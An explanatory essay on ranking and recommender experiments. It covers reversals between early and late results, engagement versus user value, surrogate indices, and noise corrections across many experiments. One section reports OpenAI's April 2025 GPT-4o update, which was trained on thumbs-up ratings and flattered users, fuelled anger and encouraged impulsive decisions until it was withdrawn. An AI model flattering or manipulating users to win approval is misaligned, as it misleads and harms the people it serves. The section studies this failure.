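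None of this implies that websites generally show too many adverts. *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2026) argues that users are more sensitive to monetary prices than to the number of adverts, and that this is one reason most platforms are free. Google's experiments are evidence about its own search pages more than ten years ago. Another firm can't work out from them how many adverts to show, and the results from LinkedIn suggest that the right number can differ a lot between services.

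### Worse service and better numbers

Poor search results, like the number of adverts, can move a firm's short-run and long-run results in opposite directions. In 2012 Ron Kohavi and colleagues at Microsoft described an experiment on the Bing search engine in which a bug gave people worse search results, yet both queries and revenue rose. People who can't find what they want have to search again, and adverts become more attractive when the ordinary results are poor. A ranking system optimised for revenue could have learned to produce the same bad results.

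The bug doesn't prove that Bing would have lost money later, but a subsequent experiment suggests it would have. Sigerson and colleagues describe a study, published in 2013, in which researchers deliberately made Bing's results less relevant. Users put more effort into rewording their queries to finish the same task, then gradually lost confidence in the search engine and came back less often.

In a similar test on its feed, Facebook gave a random group of users a ranking formula with fewer of the terms that measure quality, including those that push down clickbait and "ad farms". Cunningham and colleagues report that after one month these users were more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more impressions (times an item appeared on screen). After two years they were less active than other users.

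Facebook also tested sending people only the notifications that were relevant to them. Time spent fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the control group. YouTube's experience with tabloid-style videos followed the same course, though much faster:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed quality terms from its ranking | Impressions up about 0.4% after 1 month | Lower overall activity after 2 years |
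| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Less time spent | More time spent after 1 year |
| YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after 3 weeks | More watch time than in the holdout after 3 months |

In 2012, YouTube stopped ranking videos mainly by clicks and began to use watch time as well. Clicks fell at first, but the company reported that more users kept coming back in the long run.

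These cases measure activity, which matters to the firms partly because it brings in advertising money, so they are indirect evidence about revenue. Most of the figures come from the companies, leaked documents or journalists' books, without enough detail for an outsider to check them. The reversals also took very different lengths of time to appear. A three-month test would have caught YouTube's reversal, but it could easily have missed the one in Facebook's ranking, which appeared sometime between the first month and the end of the second year.

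### How often do early and late results disagree?

People remember these stories because the results are surprising, so the stories are a poor guide to how often such reversals happen. Most participants in the 2026 workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe did not think reversals were a common problem. In their experience, early and late effects typically have the same sign, and they agreed that published work probably exaggerates how often the sign changes.

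The participants named three exceptions:

- changes to signals of content quality or relevance
- "hyper-monetisation" in games, which raises revenue at first but drives players away
- some pricing experiments, such as those on travel sites, where customers book different lengths of time in advance

The pricing problem can arise even if customers' opinions of the company don't change. Suppose a new rule raises the price of holiday homes that are still six months from check-in. A short test counts the early bookings lost to the higher price but misses guests who would book those same homes at the last minute, so the rule can look worse than it is.

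Several large companies have published evidence that supports the workshop's view. Google's researchers found in 2024 that short-run effects usually point in the right direction. Kohavi and colleagues, who reported the Bing bug, looked for Microsoft experiments in which a statistically significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction, and found none. That definition of a reversal is strict enough to exclude an early gain that later turned into a small loss, unless the experiment was large enough to distinguish the loss from chance.

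The most systematic evidence comes from Netflix. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, studied 1,098 versions of the service from 200 experiments on its personalisation algorithms. For each version, they used the first 14 days of data to predict its average effect over 63 days. The conclusions from these predictions matched those from the full 63 days of data about 95% of the time.

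This agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because most versions made no detectable difference. About 79% had no statistically significant effect over the full period, so an analyst who ignored the data and predicted no significant effect for every version would have been right 79% of the time. The paper's figures are also slightly inconsistent. It reports that about 86.5% of the two-week results were not significant, and the gap between that figure and 79% would limit agreement to 92.5%. Some agreement is also automatic, because the 63-day average includes the first 14 days.

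The early results predicted the longer-term effects of the most important changes fairly well, but far from perfectly. Of the versions that Netflix would have launched after two weeks, 79% also had a significant positive effect over two months. The two-week results identified 65% of the versions that deserved to launch based on the two-month results.

Zhang and colleagues think this tradeoff can be worthwhile. Netflix would need to run about 53% more tests to find as many improvements with two-week tests as with longer ones, but the shorter length could allow up to four times as many tests. They assume that extra tests cost little and that engineers have enough good ideas to fill them.

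No version that Netflix would have launched on the early data turned out to be significantly harmful over 63 days. This is reassuring but doesn't rule out occasional harm. Based on the share of two-week results that were significant, there were at most about 148 such launches. If 2% of launches were truly harmful, a sample of 148 would still contain no harmful ones about 5% of the time. The 63-day period is also much shorter than the time Facebook's quality experiment took to reverse.

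### Engagement ranking and retention

Long experiments also show that ranking by predicted engagement can bring lasting benefits to a platform. Several companies have kept random groups of users on feeds sorted mostly by time. Cunningham and colleagues report that those users spent substantially less time on the platforms and were less likely to return, and that these effects lasted for months or years.

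When Facebook tried such a feed in an earlier experiment, time spent was 3% lower after ten days and still falling when the experiment ended. In experiments in 2020, people with a mostly chronological feed spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over the following three months. On Twitter, a group that had been on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users.

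The early and late results agree here, but the experiments don't isolate the effect of predicted engagement, because the companies compared chronological feeds with their full ranking systems, which also include quality scores and many other terms. Like other holdback comparisons, these experiments cover the people who read the feed, not those who post. A firm can conclude that its whole ranking system keeps users better than a chronological feed, but not that giving clicks more weight would keep more of them.

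### Effects that are slow to appear

Early results can misstate the size of an effect even when they get its direction right. In a Pinterest test of badges, the increase in daily active users shrank from 7% to 2.5%. Effects can also grow, as they did at Pandora. Workshop participants said that a change in ranking on social media can take about a month to have half of its eventual effect on the number of daily users. If the effect follows a smooth exponential curve, 15% of it has appeared after one week, 28% after two weeks, and about 88% after three months.

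The usual launch test of one or two weeks can show a small gain or loss that is hard to distinguish from random variation, even when the eventual effect is large. An effect that never changes direction can still be too small to notice when the firm decides whether to launch.

Sigerson and colleagues also warn that little systematic public evidence exists about how effects develop over time. Long experiments are expensive, so companies tend to save them for important changes. Teams usually stop ordinary experiments early if the results are very good or very bad. The participants may be right that reversals are rare, but they are judging mainly from the cases that somebody chose to follow. Those cases may never include a harmful change that looked good after two weeks and was then launched to everyone.

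The general rate also matters less to a firm that ranks by expected revenue, because the Netflix experiments tested personalisation, while decisions about adverts and prices often involve a trade-off between revenue now and customers later. The workshop's participants said that when revenue and engagement move in opposite directions in the short run, early revenue may be a poor guide to later revenue.

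Suppose a game earns $1 a month from each player and loses 5% of its players every month. The average player brings in $20 in total. The developer then adds prompts to buy extra items, which raise monthly revenue per player to $1.30 but also raise the monthly loss of players to 8%. First-month revenue rises by 30%, but the average player now brings in only $16.25 in total. Compared with the same group of players without the prompts, monthly revenue is higher for nine months, and cumulative revenue is higher for almost two years. A developer who tracks the loss of players can see the increase after the first month.

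## When does a firm's revenue diverge from what users and others value?

If a firm could measure exactly how much extra revenue each ranking decision brings in over every customer's lifetime, it would no longer mistake an early gain for a lasting one or take credit for sales that would have happened anyway. But ranking by this figure could still give customers less value than another ranking would, or harm people who never deal with the firm.

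### The case that little is lost

A customer who pays $30 for headphones presumably expects at least $30 worth of use from them. If the headphones break within a month, the customer may shop elsewhere next time, and a perfect measure of long-run revenue would include the lost sales. The firm therefore has a commercial reason to care about broken headphones, slow refunds and anything else that drives customers away. It doesn't need to measure satisfaction separately as long as dissatisfied customers leave.

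This argument relies on *revealed preference*, the assumption that people's choices show what they want. It treats choices as better evidence than survey answers because people give up money or time to make them, and almost nothing to answer a survey. People may tell a researcher that they want documentaries and then watch comedies every evening. By this reasoning, a service that gave them documentaries would be overruling them. The long experiments at Google, Facebook and YouTube also give the argument some support, because low-quality adverts and clickbait eventually reduced clicks or activity.

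The argument that revenue tracks what customers value works best for a business like a sandwich shop near an office. Customers come back every day, can judge a sandwich as soon as they eat it, and can easily go to another shop. The argument works less well for mattress sellers or divorce lawyers, because most people need them too rarely to punish a bad one by going elsewhere next time.

Even at the sandwich shop, revenue gives only a lower limit on value. The shop knows that a customer paid $8, but not whether the sandwich was worth $8.50 or $15 to them. Economists call the difference between what a purchase is worth to the buyer and what the buyer pays *consumer surplus*. Suppose an online shop can put one of two $10 products first:

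| Product | Buyers | Worth to each buyer | Revenue | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100 | $11 | $1,000 | $100 |
| Y | 95 | $20 | $950 | $950 |

Ranking by revenue puts X first, which earns the shop an extra $50 but costs buyers $850 in surplus. All the buyers are satisfied, so none has a reason to leave. A shop that can raise the price of Y will discover some of the difference in surplus, because buyers will keep paying the higher price, but a free service that earns the same from every click can't discover it this way.

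### Popular and niche items

*The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models how much value a service can miss in this way. The service shows a user two items on each visit, and the user picks one or neither. Engagement is the chance that the user picks something. Popular items are worth 1 to everyone, while niche items are worth a great deal to a few fans and −1 to everyone else. If one user in 1,000 is a fan, a niche item is worth 999 to that fan, so its average value across all users is 0. Picking neither is also worth 0. These values are averages, and the actual values vary randomly from visit to visit.

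At first, the service doesn't know which users are fans of the niche items. If these fans are rare enough, it maximises engagement by showing everybody two popular items on every visit. Users then pick something about 84% of the time, but the service never learns who the fans are.

The alternative policy starts by showing each user one popular item and one niche item. A fan almost always picks the niche item, while anyone else has about a 9% chance of picking it. Once a user passes over the niche item, the service classifies the user as a non-fan and shows only popular items. Most users therefore see a niche item only once.

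How much engagement this policy loses depends on the *discount factor*, which is how much the service values each visit compared with the one before. At 0.99, each visit counts 1% less than the previous one, so the whole future counts for as much as 100 visits today. Exploring reduces engagement on the first visit by 10.6%, but it usually ends after that visit, so total engagement falls by only 0.12%, while total user utility rises by 53.4%. With a discount factor of 0, only the present visit counts, so the policy would reduce engagement by the full 10.6% and raise utility by 29.3%.

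These figures come from formulas, and the 53.4% gain depends heavily on the assumptions. Besbes and colleagues calculate it for the limit in which fans become ever rarer and each gains ever more. Averaged over all users, the fans' gain stays at about 1 per visit, which is as much as a popular item is worth to everybody. The same formulas imply that the other users, nearly everyone, are about 0.3% worse off. Someone who doubts that one person's enormous gain can be added to other people's small losses needn't accept the 53.4% as an improvement.

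The limit also makes fans easy to find, because nobody passes over an item worth 999 to them. A real service would need more attempts to identify someone who merely likes an item a lot. Besbes and colleagues therefore simulate a service that doesn't know the values in advance. It shows every user a mix for a fixed number of visits, then settles on whichever type the user picked more often. When few users valued niche items highly, this policy produced slightly lower engagement than showing only popular items but much higher utility, as long as the service looked far ahead. The model has only one type of niche item, and its users never tire of anything or regret a choice.

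### Items that people consume and regret

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a social media user to a party guest who absent-mindedly empties a bowl of crisps. A host who judges what the guest wants by behaviour will refill the bowl, although the guest may be hoping someone will take it away.

Their model divides each user into an impulsive self, which reacts to the item on the screen, and a reflective self, which thinks about the whole visit. It treats the reflective self's preferences as the user's real ones. Four quantities describe a visit:

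- v is the average value of an item while the reflective self is still interested.
- W is what the user could have gained by spending the same time elsewhere.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self wants another.
- p is the item's *moreishness*, the chance that the impulsive self carries on regardless.

The reflective self gains v − W from each item for an average of 1/(1 − q) items. It then wants to stop, but the impulsive self continues for an average of p/(1 − p) more items, each of which costs the user W. This gives:

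visit length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net value would be negative, the user doesn't visit at all. With v = 1.5 and W = 1, for example, different feeds would have these results:

| Feed | q | p | Items per visit | Net value to user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.900 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.933 | 0 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Moreish | 0.900 | 0.800 | 14 | 1 |
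| More moreish | 0.900 | 0.833 | 15 | 0 |
| Slightly more moreish again | 0.900 | 0.850 | 0 | 0 |

The second and fourth feeds both raise engagement by half, but one makes the visit more valuable and the other removes all of its value. A service that records only the length of visits can't distinguish between them.

In this model, users leave only when a visit becomes worse than staying away. The firm's risk of losing users therefore protects them from a net loss, but they can still lose everything they used to gain. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the feed with the longest visits leaves the user with a net value of zero. Engagement rises steadily with moreishness up to that point, then drops to zero because the user quits.

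Moreish items can also be more enjoyable. If v rises by 0.4 times p in the same example, the net value climbs from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5. As p rises further, the net value falls, reaching zero when visits are almost 19 items long. The service could run a series of successful experiments without noticing when its changes began to do harm.

The harm in the model comes from treating everything people do as something they want, not from greed, since the service's only objective is its users' happiness. But this result depends on an assumption about which of a person's conflicting preferences are the real ones. Somebody who plans to read poetry on the train and watches football clips instead may simply have made an unrealistic plan and enjoyed the journey. The model also assumes that users can predict how much a visit will be worth to them. People who can't may end up worse off than if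 they had stayed away. Neither the formulas nor the crisps example measures how strongly real feeds tempt people to keep watching.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023; journal version 2025) reports a February 2023 survey of 806 Twitter users in the US about the tweets that Twitter's algorithm chose for them. Participants installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had chosen and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. They then read the tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

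The differences below are in standard deviations. A positive number means the figure was higher for the algorithm's tweets than for the most recent ones.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Wanting to see tweets like it, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see tweets like it, political tweets | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
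| Reader's opinion of those opponents afterwards | −0.17 |

The first row gives some support to revealed preference, because users liked the algorithm's tweets slightly better overall. But the improvement was very small for an algorithm that gets people to spend more time on Twitter, so extra time seems to be a poor measure of extra satisfaction. On politics, users preferred the tweets the algorithm hadn't selected.

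Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by what that person said they wanted. The new top ten were less angry and less partisan, mostly because people had rejected tweets from the other political side, including attacks on their own side. Attacks on their opponents stayed about as common. People's considered preferences can therefore also leave out things that matter, such as hearing from those they disagree with.

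The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and rating 20 tweets one by one isn't much like scrolling. The algorithm had also influenced which accounts people followed, so comparing its selections with the most recent tweets didn't fully isolate its effects.

### Engagement and quality

At the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe, many participants said that posts with high predicted engagement tended to have lower scores on the measures platforms use to rate quality, such as informativeness or spam. They described these negative relationships as large, though not universal. Facebook found the same pattern in an internal analysis in 2019.

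Several participants said the relationship was stronger for posts about politics or health. In 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to rank political posts higher in the feed. It presumably wouldn't have given up that engagement if it had thought comments and shares were a good guide to what its users valued.

Even a weak relationship can matter when a system is very selective. If engagement and quality followed bell curves with a correlation of −0.2, the top 1% of posts by engagement would average about half a standard deviation below the mean in quality.

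Two studies, however, found more untrustworthy or abusive content in chronological feeds than in the platforms' normal feeds. In the 2020 experiments with mostly chronological feeds, the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. Twitter users with a chronological feed saw "marginally abusive" posts at a rate about 8% higher than other users did. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the normal feeds in both studies also used quality scores, so ranking by predicted engagement may not be the reason they showed less of this content.

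People's choices also depend on what others have already chosen. In the MusicLab experiment, participants listened to songs by unknown artists on a website that ranked the songs by earlier downloads. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) recounts that a few songs became far more popular than the rest, and that popularity varied widely between identical versions of the site. A song's quality, which the researchers measured in a separate group, poorly predicted its popularity, so download counts on such a site partly reflect early luck.

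### Thumbs-up ratings at OpenAI

People often give ratings in the moment, as they do clicks, so ratings may not reflect their considered preferences either. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The update's training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after its release.

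In its account of what went wrong, OpenAI said that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers. It believed that the new reward and other changes had weakened the main training signal that kept flattery in check. Before the release, a small live test had suggested that users liked the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the model because the other results were good.

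OpenAI made several changes at once and didn't publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings, so its explanation is plausible but unproven. The live test is more informative about revealed preference, because users liked a model that the company soon decided was bad for them. A firm that relied on their choices over a few days would have kept it.

### Do users mind adverts?

A customer may also stay with a bad service because leaving takes too much time or money. Suppose a family keeps ten years of photographs with a storage company, and moving them would take a weekend that the family values at $200. If a rival would be worth $5 a month more to them, it would take 40 months to make up for the lost weekend. The company could let its service get somewhat worse before the family left.

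Adverts are a useful test of how much this matters, because they bring in revenue and users often find them annoying. Since 2013 Facebook has kept 0.5% of its users, chosen at random, from seeing any adverts, without telling them. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used this group to measure how nine years of adverts had affected the value people got from Facebook. In 2022 they offered 53,166 users in 13 countries money to give up Facebook for a month. Users without adverts valued a month of Facebook at $31.95, and users with adverts valued it at $31.04.

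The difference of about $0.90 isn't statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of $3.06 a month to a gain of $1.25, so adverts could reduce Facebook's value to users by almost 10% or not reduce it at all. People who saw adverts spent 9.4% less time on Facebook, with no detectable change in how much they valued it. Several of the researchers worked at Facebook's parent company, Meta, but the random assignment and long duration make this strong evidence about the effect of the number of adverts.

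Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues reached a similar conclusion without Meta's help. They recruited 1,810 American Facebook users and used a browser extension to hide most adverts from some of them. Over six weeks, this cut the share of adverts in what those users saw by 82%. They looked at 9% more posts and comments and spent about 6% more time on the site, although the increase in time wasn't statistically significant in the main analysis. They didn't ask for more money to give up Facebook than the others did, and there was little sign that they spent less time on rival sites.

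For other participants, the extension replaced each advert with one that Facebook had chosen for somebody else. Their time on Facebook fell by 13% over about 19 weeks. Users seem to tolerate many adverts if they are relevant.

Both studies support the view that a profitable number of adverts does little harm to users. But neither changed the posts between the adverts, so they can't show whether a company that depends on advertising chooses worse posts. The amount of money people demand to give up Facebook is also a choice, and may have the same faults as their clicks. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who stayed off social media were no less happy, and some were happier. Someone could honestly ask for $31 to give up Facebook for a month and then feel better without it.

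### The case against Amazon

In September 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and 17 states sued Amazon, accusing it of illegally maintaining a monopoly. *Amazon boosted junk ads, deleted messages to thwart antitrust probe, FTC says* (Los Angeles Times, 2023) describes a less redacted version of their complaint, which alleges that Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, ordered executives to accept more of the adverts that the company internally called "defects" because they didn't match what shoppers had searched for. In one example, people searching for water bottles saw an advert for buck urine.

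The FTC's complaint also alleges that Amazon's internal experiments found these adverts did not harm advertising revenue, even though Amazon knew they made searching worse, according to HotNews.ro's *SUA acuză Amazon că la cererea lui Jeff Bezos a inundat rezultatele* ("The US accuses Amazon of flooding the results at Jeff Bezos's request"), which relays a CNBC report. Amazon allegedly then added a "defect cost" to its advert auction to make as much money as possible. A cost set for that purpose would count shoppers' frustration only to the extent that it reduced Amazon's earnings.

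These are allegations, and the case hasn't gone to trial. Amazon has called the lawsuit "wrong on the facts and the law". In October 2026, a federal judge refused to delay the trial, which is due to start in late March 2027 (Koenig, 2026, *Amazon Can't Push Back FTC Antitrust Trial*). In late November, the two sides were still arguing over what the trial should cover (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Says Amazon Can't Cut Delivery From Antitrust Trial*).

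The FTC has also brought other cases against Amazon. NPR's *The U.S. sues Amazon again* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the FTC and 22 states accused Amazon of secretly inflating the prices that sellers pay for adverts. Amazon disputes this and notes that the new suit offers no evidence of harm to shoppers. In 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a separate lawsuit in which the FTC accused it of manipulating people into Prime subscriptions and making them hard to cancel. The settlement ended that case without a trial verdict on the accusation. If the accusation was true, some of Amazon's subscription revenue came from people who had already tried to cancel.

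If Amazon's experiments on irrelevant adverts found what the FTC alleges, they suggest that a shop can make its search results worse without losing revenue, at least during a test. The FTC attributes this to Amazon facing too little competition. But most shoppers may just scroll past an irrelevant advert in a second and forget it, which would produce the same revenue figures.

### People who aren't customers

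Some of the people a ranking harms were never customers, so they can't respond by leaving. Suppose a holiday rental site puts a flat that is popular for parties at the top of its list. One night there is worth $120 to the guests and the owner, after all payments, and earns the site $30. Ten neighbours would each pay $20 for a quiet night. The booking therefore does $200 of harm for $150 of benefit, but the guests and the owner are pleased and will probably use the site again. Even if the site could forecast long-run revenue perfectly and ranked by it, it would still recommend the flat, unless the neighbours got the city to fine the site or ban such rentals.

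Social media may harm outsiders in a similar way, but the effects are harder to measure. In 2020 Facebook analysed surveys in which users rated whether particular posts were good or bad for the world. Cunningham and colleagues report that posts with very high reach, especially the top 1% or 2%, were more likely than average to be rated bad for the world and less likely to be rated good. The surveys measured users' opinions about harm, which may differ from the actual harm.

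Lerman argues that ranking by predictable reactions contributes to political polarisation and poor mental health, partly because people respond quickly to posts that provoke anger or envy. Her paper proposes a theory and a research agenda, and she acknowledges that researchers still dispute whether social media causes mental health problems. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram in which changing people's feeds for up to three months did not significantly affect their feelings about political opponents.

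Those experiments compared one group of readers with another, so they would not detect the effect if millions of people learned from engagement ranking to write angrier posts that both groups then read.

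## How can experiments show whether a proxy still tracks a later outcome?

Firms can record some of the outcomes they value, but only late. A subscription service that changes its ranking in June may not know until the following June whether the change kept people subscribed. Meanwhile, it launches hundreds of other changes because they raised a quicker measure, such as clicks in the first week. When the renewal figures arrive, the service can check whether the changes that raised clicks also raised renewals.

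To test whether clicks are a good proxy for renewals, a service needs to check whether changes that raise clicks also raise renewals. Customers who click more usually stay longer, but this is weak evidence that clicking makes them stay, because people with more free time may do both. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (Chou, Gray and colleagues, 2025) gives clickbait as the classic case. Highly engaged users may be more likely to stay, but a change that only adds clickbait won't make users stay longer.

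### Prentice's criterion

Medical researchers faced this problem first, because they often can't wait years to learn whether a treatment prevents deaths. They look for a *surrogate*, a short-run measurement that predicts the treatment's effect on a later outcome. In AIDS trials, for example, researchers have used counts of a type of white blood cell as a surrogate for mortality.

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for a valid surrogate. Among people with the same surrogate measurement, the treatment they received should not help predict their later outcome. For example, if clicks meet this criterion for renewal, customers who click ten times in a week are equally likely to renew under the new ranking and the old one.

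*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) gives two requirements for using a surrogate in place of a later outcome. The change's whole effect on the later outcome must pass through the surrogate, and nothing unmeasured may influence both. A ranking that raises clicks but also leads people to buy unsuitable products fails the first requirement, because the bad purchases affect renewals separately from clicks.

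The second requirement can fail even when the first holds. Suppose half of a service's users are busy, click 4 times a week and visit on 6 days the next month. The other half have more time, click 8 times a week and visit on 14 days. In the records, each extra weekly click goes with 2 extra days. But suppose each extra weekly click causes only half a day of extra visits, and free time explains the rest of the gap. If a change added one weekly click per user, a forecast from the records would be 2 extra days, four times the true effect.

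### The surrogate index

A single measurement rarely captures everything a change does. The economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang therefore proposed combining several into a *surrogate index*, a prediction of the later outcome from a set of short-run measurements:

index(S, X) = E[Y | S, X]

Here Y is the later outcome, S is the set of short-run measurements and X is what the firm knew about the person beforehand. The right-hand side is the average later outcome among people with those values of S and X. The estimated long-run effect of a change is the average index in the group that received it minus the average index in the control group.

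Suppose a music service finds in last year's records that the chance of still subscribing after a year depends on how many days a person listened in one week. It then tests a new ranking for a week:

| Days listened | Still subscribed after a year | Share of users, old ranking | Share of users, new ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| 2–4 | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| 5–7 | 80% | 30% | 40% |

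The average index is 60% under the old ranking and 64% under the new one, so the service estimates that the new ranking will keep an extra 4% of its users. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists the three assumptions behind such an estimate:

- Within the experiment, nothing unmeasured influences both which ranking people get and how they behave. Random assignment ensures this.
- Prentice's criterion holds for the measurements in the index.
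- People with the same measurements and background have the same average later outcome in the old records and in the experiment.

Adding measurements makes it more plausible that the index captures the whole effect, but it doesn't remove hidden causes such as free time. Sigerson and colleagues, who reported on the 2026 workshop of platform experts, also warn that an index often has a much narrower confidence interval than the long-run metric itself. The interval accounts for chance variation but not for possible errors in the assumptions, so a team can be very confident in a biased estimate.

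An index can still work well. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared index-based estimates with the revenue that customers had brought in after 18 months. With more than a month of data, the two estimates of the average effect were indistinguishable. A targeting policy built directly on revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably beat the existing policy. The researchers found that the index-based policy performed similarly to one built on the true 18-month results, but Sigerson and colleagues point out that this comparison had little power to detect a difference.

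A change to a ranking formula normally stays in place, but the usual surrogate methods estimate the lasting effect of a treatment that has ended, such as a job training programme, as Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments*. If the music service keeps its new ranking, the ranking goes on affecting people after the test week, and the index leaves out that continuing effect. Huang and colleagues instead forecast in steps, using behaviour in one period to predict behaviour in the next under the same version of the product, and repeating this until they reach the date they care about.

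They tested this on two long experiments at WeChat, a Chinese social network, each with more than a million users. They hid the later periods, forecast them, and compared the forecasts with what had happened. On average, their method had 59.8% less bias than two simpler methods, one of which assumes that the early effect stays constant. Two experiments on one platform are few, but they test the method better than a simulation would because the later effects were real.

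### The surrogate paradox

A change can raise a proxy and lower the outcome even if every unit of the proxy is good for the firm. Statisticians call this the *surrogate paradox*. Suppose a new ranking adds 2 clicks for each casual browser and removes 1 click for each regular buyer:

| Users | Share of users | Change in clicks | Value of a click | Effect on average clicks | Effect on average value |
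|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual browsers | 80% | +2 | 0.1 | +1.6 | +0.16 |
| Regular buyers | 20% | −1 | 5 | −0.2 | −1.00 |
| All | 100% | | | +1.4 | −0.84 |

Average clicks rise by 1.4 and average value falls by 0.84, although no click has a negative value. The new ranking gains many low-value clicks and loses a few high-value ones.

If both groups normally click equally often, the average click is worth 1.08. A firm that multiplied the extra clicks by this average would forecast a gain of about 1.51. A surrogate index that included the type of user would give the correct forecast, because it would value each group's clicks separately. But the firm would have to know that this distinction mattered, and it might have divided its users by age or country instead.

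### Why a simple regression on past experiments misleads

A firm with a stock of old experiments can test a proxy without knowing which users differ. For each experiment, it records the measured effects on the proxy, such as clicks, and on the later outcome, such as renewals. It can then plot these pairs and fit a line to see whether experiments that raised clicks also tended to raise renewals.

Chance affects clicks and renewals in the same direction, because random assignment never produces two identical groups. If the group with the new version happens to contain a few more keen users, the experiment will show higher clicks and higher renewals, even if the change caused neither. In a plot of many experiments, these chance differences look like evidence that clicks drive renewals.

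Suppose a firm's changes tend to work like clickbait, so that each unit by which they raise clicks lowers renewals by 0.2 units on average. The slope of the line is the *covariance* of the two effects (how far they rise and fall together) divided by the variance of the effects on clicks. Chance adds to both:

| Effects | Covariance | Variance of effects on clicks | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| True effects | −0.2 | 1 | −0.20 |
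| Chance differences alone | 0.6 | 1 | +0.60 |
| Measured effects | 0.4 | 2 | +0.20 |
| Measured effects with ten times as many users | −0.14 | 1.1 | −0.13 |

The firm would conclude that clicks are good for renewals when the opposite is true. Running a thousand more experiments of the same size would only make it more confident in the incorrect estimate of +0.20. Larger experiments help because chance differences between groups shrink as the groups grow.

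This error appears in real data. Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, compared effects on a short-term and a long-term metric across 96 comparisons at Netflix. When they cut each experiment down to one million users, the slope was about 50% larger than with 15 million. The changes had such small effects that the noise was not negligible even with a million users.

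### Placebo tests and split experiments

Sigerson and colleagues describe a way to demonstrate the problem to coworkers. An analyst takes the old experiments and randomly reshuffles which users count as having received the change. These *placebo* experiments have no true effects, so any relationship between clicks and renewals in them comes from chance differences between groups. In the example, the placebo slope would be about +0.60. A firm that finds a strong slope in its placebo data should not trust a similar slope in its real data.

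The placebo figures can also be used to correct the slope. Subtracting the chance covariance from the measured one gives 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and subtracting the chance variance gives 2 − 1 = 1. Dividing the first result by the second gives the true slope of −0.20. Bibaut and colleagues' preferred correction for Netflix uses the same subtraction, but they estimate the noise from variation between users instead of reshuffling. It reduced the typical error in the covariance by about 63%. They measured that error against the same correction applied to the full-sized experiments, so the result shows that the correction makes small experiments agree more closely with large ones, but not that either matches an independently known truth.

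Another fix is to split the users in each experiment into two random halves, then measure the effect on clicks in one half and the effect on renewals in the other. Both halves received the same change, so the true effects are the same. But if one half happens to contain more keen users, that doesn't affect the measurement in the other half, so the shared noise disappears from the covariance.

A plain regression across the halves still gives too flat a slope, because noise inflates the variance of the estimated effects on clicks. In the example, halving the groups doubles that noise from 1 to 2, so the slope would be −0.2 / 3, or about −0.07. This has the right sign but is a third of the true size. To recover the true size, the firm can instead divide −0.2 by the covariance between the click effects in the two halves, which is 1 on average.

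Splitting requires records for individual users, while subtracting noise requires only totals for each experiment and one good estimate of how the metrics vary between users. Some teams instead keep only the experiments with the strongest effects, where noise matters less. Sigerson and colleagues caution that the relationship in these outliers may differ from the relationship in ordinary changes.

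### Backtesting launch decisions

A manager may care more about whether using the proxy leads to good decisions than about a slope. A *backtest* checks this by applying a launch rule to old experiments and adding up what the chosen changes did to the later outcome.

A rule for choosing which changes to launch can appear to produce gains that are really due to chance, a problem statisticians call the *winner's curse*. Suppose a firm tests 100 changes that have no effect, and chance typically moves the measured renewal rate by 0.1 percentage points (one standard error). About 50 of the changes will appear to help, by an average of 0.08 points. If the firm launches these and adds up the measured gains, it will report an improvement of 4 points that doesn't exist.

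The same curse can make a bad proxy look good. In the clickbait example, launching every change that appears to raise clicks would reduce renewals by about 5.6 units over 100 experiments. A backtest that used the same users to choose the launches and measure their results would show a gain of about 11.3 units.

Chou, Gray and colleagues therefore use different users to choose what to launch and to measure the later outcome. They divide the users in each experiment into, say, ten groups, apply the launch rule to nine, and measure the later outcome in the tenth. They repeat this until each group has served once as the test, then average the results. The average slightly underestimates how well a good rule performs, because each choice uses only nine-tenths of the usual data. Using more groups reduces that error.

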